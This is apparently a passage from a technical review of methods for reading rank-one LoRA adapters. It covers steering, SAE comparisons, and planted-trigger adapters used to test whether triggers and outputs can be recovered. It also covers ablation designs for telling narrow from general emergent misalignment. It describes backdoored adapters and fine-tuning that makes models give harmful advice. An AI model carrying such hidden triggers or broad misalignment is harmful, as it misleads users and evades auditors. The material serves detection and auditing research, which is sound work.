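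One experiment encoded a steering vector for corrigibility (willingness to be corrected) in Gemma 2 2B. The most active feature had an activation of 95.0, compared with 89.1 when the input was a vector of zeros, and the two inputs shared four of their top five features. The encoder adds a constant to each feature to offset components that ordinary activations always contain. A steering vector is the difference between two sets of activations, so those components cancel out and the constants dominate the result. Making the vector longer doesn't restore the missing components.

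The encoder also can't output negative values. Just over half of the features that responded to the researchers' prompts were more active on the prompts against corrigibility, so the vector should reduce them, but the SAE sets them to zero. A different feature can even appear active instead. One feature that the vector reduced had a cosine similarity of −0.82 with another that hardly ever responded to the prompts, and the second feature appeared active.

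Comparing v directly with the decoder directions avoids the constants and keeps the sign. The best match still has to be compared with what chance would produce, because it is picked from thousands of directions. A low cosine also doesn't rule out a feature as part of v. If v is an equal mixture of 25 perpendicular features, its cosine with each is only 0.2. Mayne and colleagues suggest running the SAE on complete activations and subtracting afterwards. For an adapter, this means encoding the stream after the adapted layer with the adapter on and then off, and comparing the features. The SAE then receives normal inputs and the differences can be negative, but the result includes the errors of two reconstructions.

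All of this assumes that the dictionary contains what the adapter writes, but *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* argues that it mostly doesn't. Its experiments used attention adapters of ranks 4 to 32, trained on Gemma-2-9B with 10,000 general instructions. When SAEs that Google had trained on the original model reconstructed the change in the residual stream, the error was 1.13 to 2.46 times the size of the change, so returning zero would have been more accurate. SAEs trained on the change had errors between 0.34 and 0.65 on new text.

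The first result is weaker than it looks because the study fed differences into an encoder built for complete activations. Mayne and colleagues' findings suggest that such an encoder would reconstruct almost any difference badly, even if the dictionary contained all the right directions.

The study also compared each feature in the new dictionaries with the closest of 16,384 existing features. The average cosine was 0.071, barely above the roughly 0.066 expected for the closest of 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions. The study interpreted the average as weak but real alignment because it used the expected cosine between two random directions, about zero, as its baseline. The median was also about 0.066. Many entries in the new dictionaries may have stayed close to their random starting values, in which case they would match existing features no better than chance, whatever the adapter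 wrote.

The study does not include a comparison between two SAEs trained separately on the original model, which would show how low such cosines normally are. Its adapters also left the model's answers to test prompts unchanged, so it provides little evidence about adapters with a strong effect on behaviour. It is therefore still unknown whether existing dictionaries cover what a behaviour-changing adapter writes. Checking this at rank one takes little work, because each adapter has only one direction to compare.

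### Adding the direction to the original model

Steering tests the effect of a direction v by adding it to the original model's residual stream at the adapter's layer, generating text and looking for what changed. A sensible strength is the size of the adapter's own addition at its most active tokens, with each sign tried separately.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared steering with other ways of reading directions whose meaning was known. They used 334 vectors computed by subtracting average activations and 119 vectors for personality traits and opinions, which were trained to change the model's preferences when added. A language model saw what each method produced and had to pick the right concept from ten candidates.

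| Reading method | Subtracted averages | Trained vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Text written by a model trained to match the direction | 96% | 84% |
| Description by a model trained to describe activations | 93% | 86% |
| Text from the steered model | 86% | 87% |
| J-lens | 85% | 71% |
| Closest passages in 10 million tokens of web text | 61% | 51% |

The second column is probably the better guide to b, because training also shapes b through its effect on the output. In that column, the J-lens did clearly worse than on the other vectors, while steering did about as well. Choosing from ten candidates is much easier than naming an unknown direction, so these percentages don't predict how often an unaided reading would be right. For rank-one adapters with planted outputs, the model trained to match directions also succeeded far more often than a corpus search.

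Steering can miss a real effect or suggest one that isn't there. A vector that works only at certain tokens may do nothing, or do damage, when added at every token. With an up-matrix adapter, a weak result may only mean that W_down b poorly approximates what the adapter writes. An effect that appears only at extreme strengths, as in Ward and colleagues' attempts, needs to be compared with the effects of random vectors.

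A clear steering effect doesn't show how b produces it. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) notes that a vector added to the residual stream alters queries, keys, values and MLP outputs at once. A model steered with b might give harmful answers because b promotes harmful words, or because b changes what later attention heads attend to. Restoring the original queries, keys or MLP outputs one group at a time can distinguish these explanations.

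### Testing the two vectors separately

If a detects and b writes, we should be able to find adapters in which only one of them works. Huang and colleagues came closest to this in their work on summaries. They tested the A side as a probe and the B side by steering the model along the directions it writes, but they did not set either side to zero.

For the second test, they took the difference between the average A-side readings on faithful and corrupted tokens, passed it through B, and added λ times the result to a model that already contained the adapter. At rank one, this would add a multiple of b. With the adapters trained on token labels, factual accuracy rose and then fell as λ went from negative to positive, which is consistent with the direction controlling faithfulness and too much of it doing harm. Adapters from ordinary fine-tuning responded much less.

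The most useful cases came from two other training methods, one that rewarded the model for preferring the better of two summaries and one that trained it to classify whole summaries as factual or not. On Qwen3-8B, their A vectors separated the tokens slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning did, scoring 0.63 and 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. Yet steering along the B vector produced a clear response in both cases. An adapter can evidently learn a direction that controls a behaviour without learning to detect where the behaviour is needed, so a convincing interpretation of the B vector is not evidence for an interpretation of the A vector.

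The weak response of the ordinary adapters is harder to interpret. The size of the push depended on the gap between the A-side averages, so an adapter that separated the tokens poorly may also have received a smaller push at the same λ. The two other methods responded despite poor separation, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the averages can be far apart even when the underlying values overlap heavily. Matching the length of the added vector across adapters would settle the question. The researchers also applied the push only where the A side separated the tokens well, and they used rank four, so the result may not transfer directly to a single pair of vectors.

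At rank one, setting either vector to zero removes the whole adapter, so only replacing a vector can separate their effects. One can keep a and replace b with the b from another adapter on the same matrix, after matching signs and lengths. Suppose one adapter makes a model give bad medical advice and another makes it answer cooking questions in French. If each a detects its topic and each b writes its behaviour, combining the first a with the second b should produce French answers to medical questions. French answers to every question would suggest that a supplies little more than a constant, and no French at all would suggest that b needs the inputs it was trained with.

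## Checking both readings against planted triggers and outputs

Researchers can't check a label such as "medical advice" on an ordinary adapter, because nobody knows the correct description. A planted adapter has a known answer because the researcher trains it to give a chosen output after a chosen trigger. A correct reading of the input vector a should recover the trigger, and a correct reading of the output vector b should recover the output. If the trigger and the output come from unrelated subjects, nobody can guess one from the other.

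In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues tested interpretability tools this way by planting 12 triggers in image classifiers, including one that caused pictures containing a fork to be labelled as cicadas. Most of the 16 tools they tried for highlighting the important parts of an image struggled to beat a simple edge detector, even when the image contained the trigger. They warn that planted triggers are not a sufficient measure of a tool's value. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), a follow-up to their benchmark, calls such tests a "basic sanity check", since not every real flaw resembles a planted trigger. Passing the test is therefore only moderate evidence for a method, though failing it is strong evidence against one.

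### Forty-eight adapters with known answers

De Schamphelaere and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this kind for rank-one adapters, training 48 of them on Qwen3.6-27B, each on the up matrix of layer 42. In 32 of them, the trigger is a common word, such as "lighthouse", and the output is three related words from another subject, such as "volcano, eruption, lava". In the other 16, the trigger is a three-digit code at the end of a sentence, as in "authenticate with your SEP code 864", and the output is a few phrases about a topic. They took the codes and topics from *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025).

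The adapters learned their tasks well. With word triggers, they fired (gave their output) on 97.7% of trigger prompts with new sentences and on 2.0% of control sentences. With code triggers, they fired on 95.3% of trigger prompts with new sentences, 4.5% of prompts with a code one digit off, 0.1% of prompts with another adapter's code, and none with random codes.

For half of the word adapters, De Schamphelaere and colleagues used the test sentences to choose which training checkpoint to keep, which can inflate the firing rate. These adapters fired on all 64 of their trigger prompts. For the other half, they chose the checkpoint using separate sentences, and the adapters fired on 61 of 64 prompts, so the inflation is small.

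These rates measure what the model wrote, not the values of a·x, so we can be more certain of what b should write than of what a should detect. An up-matrix adapter can only add multiples of b, so any push towards "volcano" must come from b. But the gate and the later layers also respond to the input, and they could help recognise "lighthouse". A failure to recover the trigger may therefore mean that the reading is bad or that a does not cleanly detect the trigger.

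### Writing text to match a direction

De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a language model to write new passages that strongly activate a given direction, whereas a corpus search can only find existing ones. The generator started as a copy of Qwen3.6-27B. It receives the direction as a vector added to its activations at a placeholder token.

The generator first trained on eight million pairs, each containing a direction and a matching text. It then wrote its own passages, which the original model processed. The reward for each passage was the highest cosine between the direction and the original model's layer-42 activations over the last 16 tokens, minus a small penalty for length. The directions came from activations on ordinary text and from SAEs. None came from an adapter, and nobody labelled their meanings.

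This objective suits a well, because we read a to find text that makes a·x large. The match is imperfect because the researchers passed a to the generator at length one, apparently without the normalisation gains, and because the generator had learned to match the stream after layer 42, whereas a reads it before that layer's MLP. The objective is less natural for b. The generator searches for text whose activations resemble W_down b, the approximate write direction, and that text will mention volcanoes only if the direction that pushes the model towards "volcano" resembles the activations produced by reading about volcanoes.

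For each direction, the researchers sampled 16 passages, cut them to 32 tokens, and counted how many contained the trigger or one of the output words. For comparison, they searched 10 million 32-token passages of web text and took the 16 with the highest cosine similarity to the direction. They also tried both methods on the actual change in the residual stream at the trigger token, averaged over eight trigger prompts.

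| Direction | Right answer | Generated text | Corpus search |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, word triggers | Trigger | 69% | 49% |
| W_down b, word triggers | Output | 85% | 2% |
| Actual change, word triggers | Output | 89% | 16% |
| a, codes | Trigger | 0% | 5% |
| W_down b, codes | Output | 21% | 2% |
| Actual change, codes | Output | 21% | 1% |

The corpus figures for word triggers cover only the first 16 adapters. In the per-adapter results for those 16, the generator scores 61% on a and 82% on the write direction. Its advantage over the corpus figures is therefore modest for a but very large for the write direction.

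A larger corpus improved only the reading of a. Increasing it from 1.25 million to 10 million passages raised the share with the trigger from 38% to 49%, but the share with an output word stayed between 2% and 4%. This makes sense, because training shapes a to respond to inputs but doesn't require b to resemble the activations of any real text.

Chance does not explain the successes. When the researchers scored the generated passages against a different adapter's trigger or output, at most 2% counted as hits, and none of the passages generated for random directions did.

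### A success and a failure

The lighthouse adapter is one of the clearest cases. All 16 passages for the input vector *a* contained "lighthouse". All 16 passages for the write direction contained an output word, and the first described the regular cycle of a volcano. The closest web passage to the write direction was about storm damage.

The satchel adapter was trained to produce "glacier, tundra, permafrost". It fired on all four of its test prompts, so it had learned its task, but none of the passages for the input vector a contained the trigger, and none of those for the write direction contained an output word. Even for the actual change in the stream, only 3 of 16 passages contained an output word. The first passage for a described a software window with nested panels and buttons, and the first for the write direction was about acid soil and low biodiversity. Someone who knew the answer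 might see a hint of a container in the panels and of tundra in the soil, but nobody could work out "satchel" and "glacier" from these passages alone.

Two other failures seem to come from using W_down b, which leaves out the gate. For the triggers "pelican" and "meadow", 0 and 1 of the 16 passages for W_down b contained an output word, compared with 15 and 16 of those for the actual change in the stream. The opposite happened with "cider", where 11 passages for W_down b contained an output word and none for the actual change did. Measuring the actual change is therefore a worthwhile second reading, but it requires prompts that contain the trigger, which someone investigating an unknown adapter doesn't have.

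### Why the codes stayed hidden

None of the 256 passages generated for the code adapters' a vectors contained the right code, though 24% contained some number and many were about sums or equations. The generator recovered the general kind of trigger but not the specific code. De Schamphelaere and colleagues expected this, because SAE features for formatted digits are among those their generator most often fails to activate (40%, compared with 12% of all features).

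A very different method also failed to recover the trigger. Goel and colleagues trained an extra adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own fine-tuning. They hid a topic behind a code in each of 4,760 sets of rank-one adapters, using 4,660 for training and 100 for testing. On Qwen3-4B, the answers about the hidden topic averaged 4.76 out of 5. When they trained the extra adapter to report the code instead, it gave the right code in none of the 100 tests on any of five models.

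They suggest that reporting a topic is easier because the model only has to set off a variant of the hidden behaviour, while reporting a trigger means running a detector backwards, which can be as hard as recovering a password from its scrambled form. They call this explanation partly speculative, and the results for word triggers show that it can't be a general rule about the input vector a. A generator could find "lighthouse" through related ideas such as ships, coasts and storms, but a random code has no meaning that could help. *LoRAcles*, a 2026 workshop paper on models that read adapter weights directly, reports some success at describing triggers that are defined by meaning.

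The code adapters were also harder to read on the output side, where the share fell from 85% to 21%. Strict word matching explains only some of the drop, because the share was still 31% when another model judged whether each passage was about the right topic. Leaving out the gate doesn't explain the drop, because reading the actual change in the stream gave no better results. So the comparison between words and codes doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger.

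Even when a trigger is hard to recover from the input vector, it may be easy to test candidate triggers against that vector. In all 75 backdoored adapters that Obidov and Guo examined, the A-side activations spiked more on prompts with the trigger than on clean ones. If someone suspects a three-digit code, perhaps because the generated passages are full of numbers, they could put each of the 1,000 candidates in the same sentence and see which gives the most extreme a·x.

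### Choosing the sign with the answer in hand

Every figure in the table is an upper bound, because De Schamphelaere and colleagues scored both signs of each direction and kept the sign that better recovered the right answer. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this kind of problem circular analysis, or "double dipping", which means using the same data to choose what to measure and then to measure it.

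With both signs pooled, the rate for word triggers is 35%, almost exactly half of the 69%, so the rate for the discarded sign must be about 1%. One sign gives passages that often contain the trigger, and the other gives passages about something else. The 69% is therefore inflated because it applies only if someone can tell which sign is right, not because it is the luckier of two noisy results. If the wrong sign is equally uninformative for the write direction, pooling would reduce the 85% to about 43%.

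One could choose the sign of a without knowing the answer by giving both sets of passages to the adapted model and the original model. The passages for the right sign should contain the trigger, so the adapted model should continue them in a way the original does not. If one set keeps mentioning lighthouses and only the adapted model keeps continuing it with volcanoes, that shows which sign is right and confirms the reading.

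For some adapters, the sign that best recovers the output is not the one that best recovers the trigger, even though flipping one vector means flipping the other. When the researchers chose the sign that best recovered the output, the figure for a fell from 69% to 43%. The gate may be responsible, because SiLU turns moderately negative numbers into small negative ones, so some neurons pass on their entry of b with its sign reversed. W_down b can then point away from what the adapter writes, which makes it risky to choose the sign from b alone for an up-matrix adapter.

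### No reliable sign of a good reading

Cosine similarity didn't separate good readings from bad ones, even though the generator was trained to maximise it. An investigator who doesn't know what was planted can check it by running a passage through the original model, but can't rely on it to tell whether a reading is right.

The best generated passages had an average cosine of 0.066 with the write directions of the first 16 word adapters. The best web passages had a higher average, 0.088, but almost never contained an output word. For the code adapters, the generated passages had nearly the same average cosine, 0.065, but succeeded a quarter as often as those for the word adapters. The cosines for a were higher but no more helpful. The highest for any generated passage, 0.303, was for a code adapter whose passages were all wrong.

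De Schamphelaere and colleagues point out that the corpus search also reached about 0.066 for random directions. That comparison understates the generator a little, because the corpus figure is the best of 320 million tokens and the generator's is the best of only about 500. The generated passages probably match the write direction better than chance, but not by enough to tell a correct passage from a wrong one.

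Agreement among the passages is another candidate. For SAE features, De Schamphelaere and colleagues found that the passages for a single feature had a median similarity to one another of 0.80 when their generator could activate the feature and 0.77 when it couldn't. The failed passages were coherent but about a related subject, much like the satchel adapter's acid soil.

### When a encodes what b writes

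Some passages for the input vector a contained the planted output. The first one for the lighthouse adapter describes "eruptions of lava from the lighthouse", which combines the trigger with two of the planted output words. Across all the word adapters, 20% of these passages contained an output word, and for the code adapters the share was 12%. The share was zero when the passages were scored against another adapter's output, so the overlap is not a coincidence.

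This problem was much worse in an earlier version of the experiment, where the researchers trained the first 16 word adapters on a single sentence frame and changed only the trigger. When given a, the generator tended to produce the output instead of the trigger, such as "volcano" for the lighthouse adapter, and it recovered only 5 of the 16 triggers. The researchers then retrained the adapters with sentences from each trigger's own subject. For 22 of the final 32 adapters, at least half of the passages for a contained the trigger. The readings of the write direction didn't change.

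This is a natural result of training, which adds to a the inputs from tokens where adding b lowers the loss. The training text contains the trigger followed by the output. Adding b at "lighthouse" makes "volcano" more likely, but adding b at "volcano" also makes "eruption" more likely, and adding it at "eruption" makes "lava" more likely. So b also helps at the output words, which outnumber the triggers. With a single frame, they were probably also the most distinctive inputs in the data. Switching the adapter off at the output tokens during training should remove their contribution to a, but the adapter would then have to produce the whole output from what it added earlier.

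The higher score with the new sentences may overstate how cleanly a detects the trigger word. If every sentence with "lighthouse" is about the coast, a can learn to respond to the coast and still score well, because passages about the coast often mention lighthouses. The cactus adapter seems to be an example. Its first passage for a was about soil moisture and plant roots and didn't mention "cactus", and only 6 of its 16 passages contained the word. Testing the lighthouse adapter on coastal sentences without a lighthouse, and on sentences that mention lighthouses but are about something else, would show how much a responds to the word itself.

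This confusion would be much harder to notice with ordinary training data. It is easy to spot in the lighthouse passage because lava is unrelated to lighthouses, but in a dataset of bad medical advice, the questions and answers are both about medicine. If the text generated from a describes someone recommending a dangerous dose, a may detect questions about doses, or it may have picked up features of the answers that b helps to produce. Comparing a·x on medical questions with a·x on the harmful answers would help to distinguish these explanations.

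### What planted adapters leave open

The planted adapters were an easy test, partly because each had a single trigger and a few specific output words. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found readable traces of training in 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, even in activations on unrelated text. It concluded that these traces are artificially strong compared with what training on diverse data would leave. A generator that recovers "volcano" in most passages may recover much less from an adapter trained on thousands of varied conversations.

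The output was also unusually easy to score, because scoring only required checking whether a passage contained "lava". Confidently giving harmful advice has no fixed vocabulary, so someone has to judge whether a generated passage expresses that behaviour, and a judge who expects to find it may see it in ambiguous text.

Each adapter also worked alone, so one pair of vectors contained everything that training had added. When several adapters produce a behaviour together, no single b has to represent it. An earlier experiment by De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggests that problems also arise when several behaviours share one adapter. They trained a rank-16 adapter on 17 planted behaviours at once, and it learned seven. An older version of the generator recovered four of the seven triggers and two of the seven outputs from the adapter's main directions.

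*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* gives a similar warning. It reduced larger adapters to the strongest rank-one part of each matrix. The reduced adapters often revealed a single planted behaviour, especially when the training documents had described it. But when a model had been trained to exploit 52 different biases, an investigating model identified none of them at rank one.

Success on one kind of planted change may not carry over to another. The extra adapter scored 4.76 on hidden topics, but it scored 1.25 (the lowest possible score is 1) when Goel and colleagues used it on models fine-tuned on news stories. The generator of De Schamphelaere and colleagues is less exposed to this problem because it was never trained on adapters, but their main results come from one model, one matrix and one layer.

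Researchers can measure the error rate in their own setting by training a few adapters with planted triggers and outputs, using the same matrices, layers, scale and training length as the ordinary adapter they want to read. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* recommends mixing the planted examples into a large amount of unrelated text. A colleague who doesn't know the triggers or outputs then reads the planted adapters together with the ordinary one and writes down a single answer for each vector. If the colleague recovers half of the planted outputs and none of the triggers, a confident description of the ordinary adapter's input vector, a, deserves little weight.

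## Judging whether an adapter carries narrow or general misalignment

Rank-one adapters that together make a model misaligned can have different effects. In a 2025 draft on the forum LessWrong, Hunter writes that Soligo and colleagues (2025) induced emergent misalignment with rank-one adapters and identified both narrow adapters, which were specific to the context of the training data, and general adapters, which induced broad misalignment. Hunter doesn't give the number of adapters, their layers or any effect sizes, so it is unclear how clearly the two kinds differed.

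If adapters divided cleanly into those that carry narrow misalignment and those that carry general misalignment, a developer could switch off the general ones, and a researcher would know which b vectors to study to understand emergent misalignment. But readings of a and b can only suggest what an adapter causes. An adapter that is active on medical questions and promotes medical words might still cause harmful answers about money.

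### What the claim needs

The easiest property to measure is whether each adapter's activation, a·x, is selective for the training domain. If a·x is zero at every token of a general question and its answer, the adapter adds nothing there and can't contribute to general harm. An activation near zero outside the domain is therefore good evidence that an adapter is narrow. A large activation outside the domain doesn't show that the adapter is general, because an adapter that is equally active on every question might still cause only bad medical advice, as Wang and colleagues' backdoor experiment suggests.

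Setting the output of an adapter, or a group of adapters, to zero shows whether the behaviour depends on it. The test uses two rates: in-domain harm, the share of harmful answers to new questions from the training domain, and general harm, the share of harmful answers to unrelated questions. Both rates should count only coherent answers, with the number of incoherent ones reported separately, because a damaged model may give fewer harmful answers only because it produces nonsense.

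Running an adapter alone, with the others switched off, can reveal an effect that removing it would miss. If two adapters can each produce general harm without the other, removing either one changes little, so both look irrelevant. Such redundancy is plausible because a single adapter can have a large effect. Wang and colleagues found that, on the task of learning to prefer risky or safe options, an adapter on one layer, anywhere from about layer 20 to layer 30, did as well as adapters on all layers. But they trained each of these single-layer adapters by itself, at rank 64, so a rank-one adapter taken from a larger set may do less.

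Finally, the division has to appear again with other random seeds, datasets and models. A single run can show that some adapters in one model do different things, but not that certain layers tend to carry general misalignment.

### The removal test in invented numbers

Suppose ten adapters trained on bad medical advice make a model misaligned. A researcher looks at their activations and write directions and suspects that three of them (group N) carry narrow misalignment and three others (group G) carry general misalignment. The original model never gives harmful answers. The numbers in this example are invented.

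| Adapters switched on | In-domain harm | General harm |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 60% | 20% |
| All except group N | 20% | 18% |
| All except group G | 55% | 3% |

Removing group N eliminates two-thirds of the in-domain harm but only a tenth of the general harm. Removing group G eliminates 85% of the general harm but only a twelfth of the in-domain harm. Each removal mostly affects a different behaviour, a pattern neuroscientists call a double dissociation.

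Either half by itself would be much weaker evidence. Imagine that there are no narrow or general adapters, and that all ten contribute to one shared push towards harmful answers. Medical questions need only a moderate push, because they resemble the training data, while other questions need a strong one. The two rates might then depend on the push like this:

| Remaining push | In-domain harm | General harm |
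|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 20% |
| 80% | 55% | 3% |
| 40% | 20% | 0% |

Removing any adapters that supply a fifth of the push gives 55% and 3%, the same as the result for group G, so group G's result doesn't require any specialisation.

The same explanation doesn't work for group N. Removing N leaves less in-domain harm than removing G (20% against 55%), which would require a weaker remaining push, but more general harm (18% against 3%), which would require a stronger one. If both kinds of harm rise with a single quantity, that quantity can't explain both differences. The case for two mechanisms therefore depends on the 18%, which can't be measured by removing only the supposedly general adapters.

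The 20% in-domain harm that remains without N is consistent with the result. If the other adapters make 18% of answers harmful whatever the subject, roughly 18% of medical answers should be harmful too. A drop to zero would be stranger, since a generally misaligned model would then behave well on the subject it was trained to be harmful about.

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) report a double dissociation between writing harmful answers and refusing to write them. They removed small groups of a model's weights by setting them to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing the weights for harmful answers cut a harmfulness score from 0.55 to 0.04, while the refusal rate stayed high (0.85 before and 0.99 after). Removing the weights for refusal cut the refusal rate to 0.06, but the model could still write harmful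 answers, with a harmfulness score of 0.73. This shows that a double dissociation can be found in a language model, but the example concerns obeying harmful requests, which is a different problem from emergent misalignment.

### Matching the groups and removing others at random

Groups of adapters can look specialized when they only differ in strength. Suppose again that there is one shared push, with three strong adapters supplying 60% of it and three weak ones supplying 20%. Removing the strong adapters leaves 20% in-domain harm, while removing the weak ones leaves 55% in-domain harm and 3% general harm. A researcher who measured general harm only for the weak group could mistakenly call the strong adapters narrow and the weak ones general.

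The groups should therefore contain the same number of adapters and have a similar overall effect. One measure of that effect is the average length of the vector each group adds to the residual stream. Another is how much removing the group changes next-token probabilities on ordinary text, as in Ward and colleagues' layer ablations, although a large change doesn't reveal which behaviour an adapter serves.

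Removing random groups of adapters shows how unusual the results for N and G are. With ten adapters there are only 120 groups of three, so the researcher can test them all. If many of those groups remove most of the general harm and little of the in-domain harm, G's result isn't unusual. This comparison is fair if the researcher chose N and G beforehand, from readings of a and b. If the researcher chose them because their removal results looked selective, some of that selectivity is due to chance, and the groups need a second test on new questions.

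The number of answers needed depends on the conclusion. With 400 answers per condition, the 18% has a margin of error of about 4 points, which is small enough to distinguish it easily from the 3% or less that a single push would allow. Showing that N contributes nothing to general harm is much harder. The drop from 20% to 18% has a margin of error of more than 5 points, so N could account for over a third of the general harm.

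These margins also treat the answers as independent, but answers to the same question are not. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found that a misaligned model never gave harmful answers to some questions but gave them nearly half the time to others. Sampling more answers to the same eight questions would therefore help less than adding questions.

### Other explanations for a division

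#### One mechanism spread over the layers

A mechanism spread over many layers can keep working after several of them are removed, which makes each look unimportant. Orgad and colleagues tested this for the weights behind harmful answers. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, removing all the selected weights brought the harmfulness score to 0.13, but removing only those in the first half of the layers left it at 0.70, and removing only those in the second half left it at 0.63. Someone who tested just one half might have concluded that it mattered little. For refusal, by contrast, the weights in five to seven consecutive layers were enough to reproduce the full effect in all three models they tried.

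The order in which behaviours appear during training also fits a single mechanism. Schreiber and Goldstein report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that models master the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned, and that stopping early usually avoids the misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance. A single effect that strengthens during training would produce this pattern if broad misalignment required a stronger effect than the narrow task. A separate general mechanism that develops later would also produce it. Removing adapters at several checkpoints could help distinguish these explanations.

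#### Later adapters responding to earlier ones

Suppose a later adapter's activation is 5 on medical questions, and 4 of that comes from what an earlier adapter wrote to the residual stream. Removing the earlier adapter also removes four-fifths of what the later one adds. If in-domain harm falls, the earlier adapter looks like the source, but it may only detect medical questions and activate the later adapter, which causes the harm.

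One can separate the two effects by removing the earlier adapter while holding the later ones at their activations in the complete model. If the harm returns, the earlier adapter was acting through the later ones. During generation, this requires running the complete model alongside the modified one on the same text and copying the activations at each token. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used this kind of side-by-side run to replace parts of a model as it generated text.

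#### A weak adapter mistaken for a narrow one

In-domain harm is usually more common than general harm, so a small effect is easier to detect there. Suppose an adapter causes a tenth of each kind. In the example above, removing it would lower in-domain harm from 60% to 54% and general harm from 20% to 18%. With 1,000 independent answers per condition, the first drop is 2.7 standard errors, which most researchers would accept as real, and the second is only 1.1. The adapter would seem to affect only the training domain, even though it causes the same share of both kinds of harm.

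One remedy is to multiply the weak adapter's output until it affects in-domain harm as much as a strong adapter does. If general harm still doesn't change, the adapter is probably narrow. The test is valid only if the answers remain coherent, and the result is less convincing the more the adapter has to be amplified.

### Removing general harm and keeping the narrow behaviour

Two studies come close to the result for group G, although neither removes adapters. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad advice and looked for SAE features at layer 20 that could cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned one. They chose 20 such features, using a model trained on bad financial advice. They then repeated the training, adding a penalty whenever one of these features moved in the harmful direction.

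Averaged over six training domains, general harm fell by 93%, while the bad advice the models were trained to give became only about 4% less frequent. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. Penalising random features did not work, so general damage is an unlikely explanation.

Orgad and colleagues selected weights that supported the answers of a model trained on one kind of bad advice (medical, financial or about extreme sports). They set those weights to zero in the original model before fine-tuning it. The fine-tuned models showed less general misalignment but still learned the narrow behaviour. Removing weights selected for one domain often helped with another, while removing random weights did not.

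Together, these results make it credible that narrow harm can exist without general harm. But a single mechanism could also explain them, if it causes in-domain harm at a lower strength than general harm. Showing that there are two mechanisms would also require an intervention that removes the in-domain harm and leaves the general harm in place, and neither study has one.

There is also reason to doubt that the other half is common. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe a later paper by Soligo and colleagues (2026) as arguing that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to a task. If so, much of the in-domain harm may be general harm that appears on medical questions, and a separate narrow group may contribute little.

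When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, general harm returned despite the penalty, even when they froze every layer after layer 20. Replacing the layer-20 activations with the original model's at each generated token eliminated it again, so the general harm in that model depended on changes at or before layer 20. This still isn't evidence of specialisation, since the narrow behaviour may depend on the same layers.

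### Attention heads shared by three misaligned models

An attention block has several heads, each moving information between tokens separately. Haseeb and Tahir examined whether the same heads matter in models trained on different harmful data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations, using rank-32 adapters on the attention and MLP matrices.

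For each model, they computed a misalignment direction by subtracting the average activations on 50 aligned answers from those on 50 misaligned answers to the same prompts. They then copied the output of one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the layer-23 activations towards that direction. Of the 368 heads they ranked, three were among the top five in all three models. If each top five were drawn at random, the chance of at least one head appearing in all three would be about one in a thousand.

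Random draws are too weak a baseline, though, because some heads may strongly influence layer 23 after any fine-tuning, harmful or not. Applying the same ranking to the heads of a model trained on good medical advice would show how much of the overlap is generic.

Generated answers provide the better evidence. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the original model's outputs, then did the same for ten random sets of five heads from the same layers. The table shows the rates of general harm.

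| Training data | Fine-tuned model | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The effect is large for the financial and sports models and smaller for the medical one, and coherence didn't fall. In the medical model, random heads also removed some of the harm, and the 95% interval for the difference from random heads is 1.7 to 20.2 percentage points. Each rate comes from 16 answers to each of only nine prompts, and each model comes from a single training run.

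The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between models. When Haseeb and Tahir replaced the heads' outputs in one model with those from another, the replacements restored on average between 59% and 119% of the heads' effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers over aligned ones. The models apparently use these heads in similar ways despite their different training data.

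This supports a shared mechanism for general misalignment, but it is little help in identifying which adapters are general. The shared heads are in layers 18 and 21, and their outputs may have changed because adapters in earlier layers changed their inputs. The method could only find heads before layer 23, so heads in later layers could also be involved. Haseeb and Tahir also didn't measure in-domain harm after replacing the heads. If bad medical advice fell just as much as general misalignment, the heads would contribute to both.

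### A persona subspace that exists before fine-tuning

Nadaf looked for structure shared across domains in a model that had not yet been made misaligned. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answer twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Since the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected only the description of the speaker. For each of four domains, including code and extreme sports, Nadaf summarised these differences with a subspace spanned by four directions. The subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, where identical subspaces would score 1 and random ones 0.0008.

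Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing this subspace from its activations at every step. General harm fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model raised general harm to as much as 45.4%, while adding a random vector had no such effect.

These results are strong evidence for a shared cause, but the narrow behaviour disappeared too. The model's score for giving the bad advice it was trained on fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Narrow and general harm may have the same source, or the model may have lost the ability to play any reckless character. The drop is also partly a product of the measurement. The scores for narrow and general harm both come from the same judgement of how aligned an answer is, so an intervention that makes all answers more aligned lowers both. A separate test, such as whether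 the advice is medically wrong, would be more informative.

The timing of the removal also mattered. Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model reduced general harm by only 36% (95% interval: 17% to 52%). This operation is closer to switching off trained adapters, and the result suggests that the harm may also be expressed outside the subspace.

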